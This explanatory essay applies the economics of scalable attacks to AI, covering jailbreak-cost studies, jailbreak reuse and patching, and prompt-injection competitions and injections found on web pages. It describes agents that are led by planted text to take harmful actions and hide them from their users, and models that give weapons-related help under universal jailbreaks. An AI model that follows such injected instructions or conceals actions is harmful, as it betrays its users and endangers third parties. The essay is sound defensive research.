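# How the scalability of attacks shapes which AI vulnerabilities matter most

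## What makes an attack scalable

In computer security, an attack is scalable when its total cost barely depends on how many targets it has. Spam is a familiar example. A targeted attack, like a burglary, needs separate effort for each target. This distinction comes from research on the economics of online crime. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because very large numbers of people use the same few models. Many of them also let agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) read their email, browse the web and install software for them. How much a flaw in these systems matters depends partly on how many people an attacker can reach through it and how much each additional person adds to the attacker's costs.

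Suppose one attacker writes a fraudulent email and sends it to a million people, while another spends a month studying one company executive before writing to him. The first attacker pays once for a mailing list, some software and a convincing message. This fixed cost is the same for one recipient as for a million, and her marginal cost, the cost of reaching one more target, is close to zero. Phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, work this way. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) notes that once the infrastructure is in place, ten million of them cost hardly more than five million. The second attacker has a small fixed cost and a very large marginal cost, since another executive would take another month.

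The two attacks also differ in reach, which is the number of people, agents or systems an attack gets to, whether or not it succeeds. And they differ in severity, which is how much harm a successful attack does to one victim. Someone who falls for the mass email might lose fifty dollars, while the executive might transfer several million from a company account.

### Why most careless users escape harm

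Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, drew the line between scalable and targeted attacks in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). His test is what happens to the attacker's cost when the number of targets doubles. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, a scalable attack has C(2N) < 2C(N); in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* he tightened this to "far less than". A targeted attack has C(2N) = 2C(N). The reward takes the same form in both cases:

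R(N) = N × Y × V

Y is the yield, the share of attacked users who succumb, and V is the average amount the attacker extracts from each victim. Doubling the number of targets therefore doubles the reward for both attackers, but more than doubles the scalable attacker's profit. Herley said in a talk covered by Threatpost that in that position "you attack everyone as often as possible."

A scalable attack can reach far more people than a targeted one for the same money. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, and values that hour at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's reward, she has to earn about 900,000 times as much per target, through a higher yield, a higher value per victim,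 or both. In another of Herley's examples, a scalable attack reaches 10,000 times as many people as a targeted one. Even if the targeted attacker extracts 1,000 times as much from each victim, she needs ten times the yield to match the scalable attacker's reward.

A higher success rate alone seldom makes up for a targeted attack's smaller reach. Herley cites a phishing study in which generic emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement does little for an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. Mass attackers also drive down the price of what they steal, such as passwords and hijacked computers, by flooding the market. The targeted attacker cannot respond by attacking more people, because each target still takes her the same effort.

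A targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average, so value must be concentrated in a few people and visible from the outside. Wealth is concentrated enough that *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. Time spent attacking anyone else lowers her average return. Herley uses this to explain why so many people neglect basic precautions and come to no harm, since a careful, individual attack on them would lose the attacker money.

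The argument rests on the broader condition that a profit-seeking attack must make money on average. Herley writes this as E{G} − C > 0, where the expected gain E{G} covers all attempts, including failures, and the cost C includes finding victims and turning access into money. A trick that works well in a single case can fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, gives the example of guessing passwords from pets' names. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

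Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates when attacking everybody makes sense. If only 1% of users would yield anything, the net gain from each of them has to exceed 99 times the cost of one attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to choose among targets, which is hard. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he has to find an observable trait about 500 times more common among the profitable users than among the rest. Herley argues that this is why the scammers say they are from Nigeria. Sending the opening email costs almost nothing, but every reply commits the scammer to a long correspondence. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so he wastes less time on people who will never pay.

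The scam shows that an attack may scale at one stage and stop scaling at the next. The same is true of stealing bank passwords. Thieves can collect passwords by the million, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thieves need "money mules", people who receive the money and pass it on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for one or two transactions. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits the business. A realistic estimate of marginal cost has to include getting the money out as well as the break-in.

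He also points out that scalable attacks are a minority of attack types, since any attack that needs physical proximity or research into the target doesn't scale. They are conspicuous too, because an attacker who reaches millions of people alerts defenders and competitors. Even so, he thinks nobody can safely ignore them, and he looks among targeted attacks for ones that people can neglect.

### Cost per victim

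A more recent formula states the attacker's choice in a single line. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, adapt it from earlier work on the economics of ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for their return:

value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

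An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, and developing one is a fixed cost. Understanding a program well enough to break it takes about the same work whether it has a thousand users or a million, although popular programs tend to be better tested and therefore harder to break. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular software.

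Attackers also make money in the most generic way available, through ransomware, which works on almost any computer that stores data. Working out what would hurt each owner most has traditionally taken human labour. Carlini and colleagues expect large language models (LLMs) to do this work cheaply, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise predicts a lower marginal cost for customised attacks.

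The profit from an attack on an AI system is often impossible to know, while its cost and success rate are easier to estimate. It is therefore useful to separate out the cost side. Let F be the fixed cost, N the reach, m the marginal cost and s the share of reached targets that the attacker compromises. Total spending is F + mN and the number of victims is sN. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per victim = (F/N + m) / s

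An attack with a fixed cost of $10,000, no marginal cost, a reach of 100,000 targets and a success rate of 1% costs ten cents per target. Since one target in a hundred becomes a victim, it costs $10 per victim. An attack with a fixed cost of $100, a marginal cost of $200 per target, a reach of 50 targets and a success rate of 20% costs $202 per target and $1,010 per victim. The two attackers spend nearly the same amount in total ($10,000 and $10,100), but the first has 1,000 victims and the second has ten, even though the second attack's success rate is 20 times as high.

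The relative gap widens as the attacks grow. If both attackers double their reach and nothing else changes, the first's cost per victim falls from $10 to $5 and the second's from $1,010 to $1,005. The second attacker's cost per victim cannot drop below m/s, or $1,000, however many people they pursue. So a defence that adds even a small marginal cost can do more against a scalable attack than one that makes the first break-in harder. Herley mentions a proposal to charge senders a tiny sum for each email, and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program sits in memory so that an exploit built for one machine does not work unchanged on the next.

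An attack with a negligible marginal cost can still have a high cost per victim, because its success rate, s, can be negligible too. Herley cites a yield of eight buyers per 100 million emails for pharmaceutical spam. At that rate, a $2,800 mailing of 350 million emails produces 28 buyers, at a cost of $100 per buyer. Herley concedes that yields this low leave the targeted attacker some chance of competing. Any estimate for a scalable attack is therefore very sensitive to the success rate, which is also the quantity most likely to differ between a laboratory and the real world.

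The measure is compatible with the profit formulas. An attack is profitable when the average takings from a victim exceed the cost per victim, so the first attacker in the example needs to take more than $10 from each victim on average, and the second more than $1,010. But the measure doesn't account for severity. Losing an afternoon counts the same as losing a pension, so anyone comparing vulnerabilities has to consider severity separately.

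Reach depends on the design of the system as well as on the attacker's effort. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, measure it for cryptographic protocols by counting how many users an attacker affects with each secret he breaks. Web browsers trust certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. An attacker who obtains a top-level authority's signing key can deceive everyone who relies on it, so breaking one secret affects all users. In a "web of trust", participants vouch for one another instead. In one such network, measured in 2009, compromising the best-connected participant's key would have directly affected 965 of 39,796 members, or about 2.4%. Hetzel and colleagues also doubt that Herley's conclusion about personalised attacks still holds now that AI can personalise them.

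### Four kinds of attack on AI systems

The attacks that matter most for AI differ in who pays, who is reached and who suffers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. The attacker is the model's user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the attacker's goal as misuse, meaning getting around restrictions that the developer imposed, for instance to prevent harm to others. The attack targets the model's safeguards, but the people at risk are third parties who may never have used the model, and their number depends on what the attacker does with the answer.

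Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and so makes the system act for the attacker instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to approve the candidate. The victim here is the recruiter. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, since they only predict the next piece of text from everything before it, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete remedy will ever exist. The reach of an injection depends on where the attacker puts it. One recruiter reads a job application, while a popular web page may pass through thousands of agents. (Some writers also use the term for instructions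 that a user types in directly.)

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers collect text from many public sources, and an attacker who controls even a few of them can add poisoned material. The result may be a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. The attack deceives the developer first, but its victims include anyone who later encounters the planted behaviour while using the model. The attacker has to poison the data only once, however many people go on to use the model.

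A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they install and trust. Ordinary software has always had this weakness, and Vassilev and colleagues note that AI adds new kinds of component, including third-party models and plugins. They also classify data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, because developers take training data from strangers too. Separating the two makes the victims easier to count, because a poisoned model affects the people who use it, while a malicious component affects the people or organisations that install it, along with whatever their systems can access.

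### Attackers who do not want money

This economic analysis describes attackers who want a profit. Herley divides cybercrime into financial and non-financial branches and analyses only the first. He observes that non-financial attackers often have an easier task, because they succeed as soon as they get in and don't have to turn access into cash. Carlini and colleagues likewise set aside attacks motivated by curiosity, ideology, espionage or national security, on the grounds that financially motivated attacks are much more typical.

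The cost per victim still matters to spies, saboteurs and terrorists, who also have to pay for tools and time, but it is a much poorer guide to what they will do. A spy may target one particular ministry and spend whatever that takes. A terrorist may need a jailbreak to work only once, if the answer helps him hurt a great many people.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how profit-seeking attackers and states choose targets when many AI agents depend on one shared, well-defended system. Profit-seeking attackers spread their efforts over softer targets at the edges, and attack the shared system only when enough agents depend on it to outweigh the extra cost and the risk of retaliation. A state preparing to cause disruption is nearly indifferent to cost. High costs therefore deter most attackers from the shared system, but not the few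 who could do the greatest damage there. Because past attacks were largely criminal, we can learn very little about those few from the record.

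## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

The fixed cost of a jailbreak is the cost of finding one that works. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, estimated this cost for four leading models. The estimates ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start again with every question. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares such a jailbreak to a "reusable key".

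The team built its jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to try, so the team picked 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to expose their weaknesses) then put together another 500 by hand, favouring components that had worked well in the past.

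The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half of them asked for technical information with little or no legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim openly. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

Trying 1,500 jailbreaks on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken more than two million queries. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. The team then tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests with the same threshold, and used the full set of 72 only for those that passed again.

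Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request. The team sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, and the other three models did so on two in total.

### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
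|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

Expertise greatly increased the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks. For Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains at once, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. Expert guidance and random search were most successful against the same models and in the same domains, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than discovering new ones.

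Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. That makes it hard to accept the launch post's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. Discussing the strength of the biology safeguards in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave says that developers started with biology and that their voluntary commitments concentrated on it. Dangerous questions are also easier to distinguish from legitimate ones in biology.

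The true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than the table shows. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. When people reviewed 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those error rates are accurate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

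In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also blocked at least four-fifths of plain biology requests before generating any text, which suggests that the protection is real. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of protection in biology than in cyberattacks, where the graders missed only 11% of the successes.

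### The average cost and the cost of the first

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, calculated by dividing the team's total spending on random search by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first.

In the simplest case, an attacker tests combinations one by one, and the expected cost of the first success equals the average cost per success. Random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 in total, or about $58 for each of the 63 combinations that worked. Each test cost about $3.65 and roughly one combination in 16 worked, so the attacker would also expect to spend about $58 to find the first.

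Timm and colleagues arrive at higher figures because they imagine an attacker who wants to be sure of what he has found. Their estimate is roughly

cost of the first = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise he continues to 103 attempts, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Combinations that barely clear the threshold count for less. So do near-duplicates: ten minor variations on one idea count as little more than a single discovery, while ten unrelated jailbreaks count as ten. (Near-duplicates would not slow down an attacker who drew at random from FAR.AI's own pool, where only the share of working combinations matters. The correction makes more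 sense for attackers with a different collection, which may lack the one idea that works.)

On this basis, the first universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and the first for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581, excluding biology. The two measures can differ widely. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the average cost is $24, but the first jailbreak costs $206. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screen and ran the full test on every combination would pay $954. When the team varied the settings of its method, the dollar amounts changed several-fold, but the order of the models stayed the same.

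### How to bound a cost when nothing turns up

No average can be calculated for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because there were no successes to divide by. But a long run of failures is still evidence that successes are rare.

Suppose that a share p of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% if p is 0.3%. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work (statisticians call this the rule of three). An attacker who also picks combinations at random should therefore expect to try at least 333 before finding one that works. Multiplying that minimum by the cost of testing each combination gives a lower bound on the expected cost, which Timm and colleagues put at $14,200 if their pool contains a universal jailbreak at all.

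The $14,200 bound applies to the average search, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound also depends on how much searching FAR.AI did. A test ten times as large that also found nothing would have given a bound about ten times as high. FAR.AI reports the same bound wherever it found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better defended in biology than Grok 4.5.

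### What the dollar figures leave out

The estimates cover the fees for querying the models but not the expert's time, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues therefore offer them as a comparison between models, not as the absolute price an outsider would pay.

The test's largest omission is attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Each of these needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive to repeat across the whole test. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against those models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that the two models resisted a large set of prepared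 attacks, but they don't show that nobody can break them. Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to do it. For illustration, three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would come to $12,000 in labour.

The test also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaking can make a model less accurate, and Gleave cites research from ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found that this loss of accuracy nearly disappears in newer models, so Gleave advises against relying on the loss for safety.

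The results describe the models available in July 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind has released Gemini 4 Neon, and FAR.AI plans to update its public leaderboard with each major release. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, covers both newer models but measures only the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, this is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons. These rates don't show whether a successful jailbreak would also work on other requests.

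### Measuring the cost in hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team took about ten minutes to break the older one and over seven hours to break the newer one. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two leading systems from 2024 and 2025. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

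Hours measure the skilled labour that FAR.AI's figures omit, but they depend on who does the work and what they already know. Davies calls them a rough measure. The ten-minute result, for instance, came from a public attack that his team already knew about, so it reflects the time needed to reuse a jailbreak more than the time needed to find one.

The Institute's figures also vary with the subject and the company. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment by developers, for example in separate programs that screen conversations. More capable models were only slightly harder to break. FAR.AI's results fit Davies's explanation, since Timm and colleagues trace the strongest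 safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences.

### Measuring the cost in computation

Human hours are hard to compare across teams, and most academic studies instead report an attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that this treats all attempts as requiring equal resources. It also hides how many attempts a model resisted. If one model complies on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, a ten-attempt test gives both a success rate of 100%.

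Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the "work factor" from classical security, where engineers rate a system by the computation needed to break it. They add up the arithmetic operations for everything in the attack, including any extra models that help to write or judge the prompts. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it processes. The researchers then record the average total at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

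One study tested three published attacks on ten small models with freely available weights and up to eight billion parameters. In one model family, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the cost of the most expensive attack by 20 but that of the cheapest by only 2.8. The cheapest attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. Since attackers can choose the cheapest method that works, most of the apparent protection from the larger model would make no difference to them.

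Extra safety training raised the computation needed for the most efficient attack on one model by about 16%. But it also made the model more vulnerable to the least efficient attack, which reached a 50% success rate only after the training. Attacks on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much computation for harassment, the most demanding category of harm, as for cybercrime, the least demanding. A model's average across categories can therefore overstate the computation an attacker needs to get a particular kind of harmful help.

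Even the most compute-intensive attack took only three to ten hours on one graphics card to work through 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The models tested were small and ran without the outside filters that companies put around their products, so the results are weak evidence of how much computation it would take to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two methods also estimate different costs. FAR.AI estimates the fixed cost of finding a jailbreak that works across a domain, while Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the average cost of breaking one request. An attack that incurred this average cost for every new question wouldn't scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues did find some potential for reusing attacks across models. Attacks they prepared on a model with 0.5 billion parameters transferred to one with eight billion on 15% of requests, but more work on the small model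 soon stopped helping.

### Reusing and patching a jailbreak

Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it for little more than the price of their queries. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, that fixed cost comes to $14 each. A high fixed cost can stop an individual from searching for a jailbreak, but it doesn't protect against people who get one from somebody else.

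A jailbreak written for one model can also work on a later one. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues then used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for their own test of the four models.

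When a company that runs a model on its own servers learns of a jailbreak, it can change the safeguards for all users at once, making the jailbreak useless to everyone who has it. The more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the company is likely to notice, as with Herley's mass attackers, so the finder has a reason to keep it secret. The interview with Gleave compares jailbreaks for the strongest models to "zero-days", software flaws that are valuable because the maker doesn't yet know about them. A jailbreak with a high fixed cost may therefore stay with a few people, even though copying it would be free.

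Patches can also be too narrow. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead of copying the prompts. If a patch blocks one prompt but not the idea behind it, an attacker only needs to find a new variation, which would not cost much for Grok 4.5.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, have no comparable remedy. They can release a safer version, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak may keep working on those copies indefinitely. Anyone with a copy can also alter the model to remove its safeguards. Breaking these models takes little upfront work. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an advanced open-weight model, and according to a summary of Davies's talk, such models are 15 times easier to compromise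 than closed ones.

Attackers can also switch models. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, they can try Grok 4.5, or download a model and run it privately. They can use the easiest jailbreak for any model capable enough to help, so a developer that strengthens its own safeguards may push some misuse to other models. Safeguards give the most protection when the strongest model can do something dangerous that weaker ones can't.

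Companies can also raise the marginal cost by banning accounts that attempt jailbreaks. Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers make new accounts cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that each banned account costs the attacker money. Like the small charge per email in Herley's example, the deposit would matter most to people who need many accounts and would hardly deter someone who needs only one good answer.

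None of these costs is a cost per victim, because someone who gets harmful information from a jailbreak still has to act on it to hurt anyone. Each person planning a chemical attack needs materials, equipment, a place to work and some practical skill, even if others have already used the same jailbreak. Finding dangerous information can scale while using it does not, as with Herley's stolen bank passwords. A jailbreak shared by 10,000 people may lead to no victims, or one of those people may kill hundreds. Cyberattacks are easier to scale, because someone who uses a jailbreak to write malicious software can send the same program to thousands of computers.

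## Prompt injections that work on many models and tasks

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection can do harm without further work by the attacker, because the agent that reads the planted text carries out the harmful action. One text can reach many agents, but they run on different models and do different tasks, so an injection that works on one may fail on another. How far an injection scales therefore depends on how well it transfers, meaning how well it works on models and tasks it wasn't made for.

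The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

### How the competition worked

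The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent uses tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it works on software, and in eight it operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario begins with the agent partway through an ordinary task. The attacker controls one thing the agent reads, such as an email, a code file or an advertisement on a web page.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox also contains a marketing email that an attacker wrote to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

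In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid it in only about half of those. The competition's results therefore understate how often an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered would succeed.

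With both requirements in place, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an opening round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability explained little of the difference. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, compared with 8.5% against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding new attacks on even the most resistant model when the competition ended.

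### Attacks on the strongest model transfer best

To measure transfer, the team selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They reran them on all 13 models and two others, but used only 2,449 for models that can't process images. Each attack stayed in its original scenario, so the experiment measured transfer between models but not between tasks. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test, and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5.

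An attack's success on other models also depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-defended model requires exploiting something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models.

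The exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. The sample is only 44 attacks from at most 13 scenarios, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate transfer. Many attacks failed when the team reran them on the same model they had originally succeeded against, so a single rerun is a noisy measure.

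The same pattern appeared in an earlier competition with different models, which makes a fluke less likely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. The attacks also transferred to two models that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

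This pattern means that the injections that take the most attempts to find can also be the most widely usable. Participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose one attacker needs 200 attempts to find an injection that works on 60% of agents, while another needs 12 attempts to find one that works on 30%. If 10,000 agents read each injection, the first attacker compromises 6,000 of them and the second compromises 3,000.

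The second attacker still has the lower cost per victim, but the first may well make more money, because 188 extra attempts brought 3,000 extra victims. With only ten readers, the same 188 extra attempts would bring three more victims. Searching for an attack on the strongest model therefore makes most sense for someone who expects to reach many agents, especially if they don't know which models those agents use. As a result, people who use a weaker model are exposed to attacks developed against a stronger one.

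### Families of near-identical attacks

An injection that transfers between models may still work for only one task. To look for transfer between tasks, Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of the successful attacks and linked those that were very similar. They found five families that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest contains 63 submissions, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 present the agent's situation as a simulation that the attacker's text controls.

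Each of these 63 submissions has to name the action that the attacker wants in its scenario, so the wording differs slightly even within a family. The team identified the families after the competition, using only successful attacks. A participant may have tried the same wording in other scenarios and failed, so the count of 21 doesn't measure how often the approach works.

Even so, the families suggest that adapting an attack to a new task can take little work. One participant wrote all 63 members of the largest family, and three of the other four were also each written by one person. Once a participant had the basic idea, adapting it to another scenario took a few changed words and some further attempts.

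The 2025 competition provides a more direct measurement, although on older models. One of its attacks was a template into which an attacker could insert almost any harmful request. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios tested, and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. Zou and colleagues cite attacks like this as evidence that adapting an existing injection takes little effort or money.

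### What each success cost

The 2026 competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and 8,648 successes, which works out to about $4.60 per success. The 2025 competition's prize pool of $171,800 works out to about $2.80 per success. The cost per success varied widely between models. The 2026 prize money comes to about 15 cents per attempt, and at that rate a success cost less than $2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $30 against Claude Opus 4.5.

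The $4.60 is not a market price because it leaves out the participants' time, which was probably worth much more than the prizes. If each attempt took two minutes and an hour of work is worth $25, labour adds about $26 per success. Some participants presumably also competed for fun or reputation, whereas a criminal would expect money. The total of 8,648 also includes many near-copies, so the cost per distinct idea is higher.

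The participants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action it had to cause. An outsider would have to find out, for example, which deadline email is in the victim's inbox, and repeating that research for each victim would turn a scalable attack into a targeted one. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen what an agent reads and does. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

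The drop in successes from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that injections have become rarer or harder. The 2025 competition was much larger, allowed direct attacks through the chat window as well as hidden ones, and did not require concealment. Its published success rates (27.1% for hidden injections and 5.7% for direct attacks) are shares of user sessions, while the 2026 rates are shares of attempts.

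### Injections on live web pages

Outside competitions, people already plant injections on web pages, but most of these injections are crude and few are designed to steal anything. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two other sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

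Just 54 templates account for 95% of these injections, and one template appears on more than 1,000 websites. Copying a text takes almost no effort. But website operators themselves planted about 80% of the injections in the web archive, often to keep AI systems away from their content. The 15,387 injections fall into overlapping groups. About 8,900 are meant to disrupt the AI system, for example by telling it to return random numbers. About 4,100 tell it not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promote a product, website or job candidate, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

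These injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text followed it 8% of the time, because removing the page's code also removes clues that the text was hidden from human readers. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed it in five of 800 runs. The test covered only summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money might respond differently and could do more harm.

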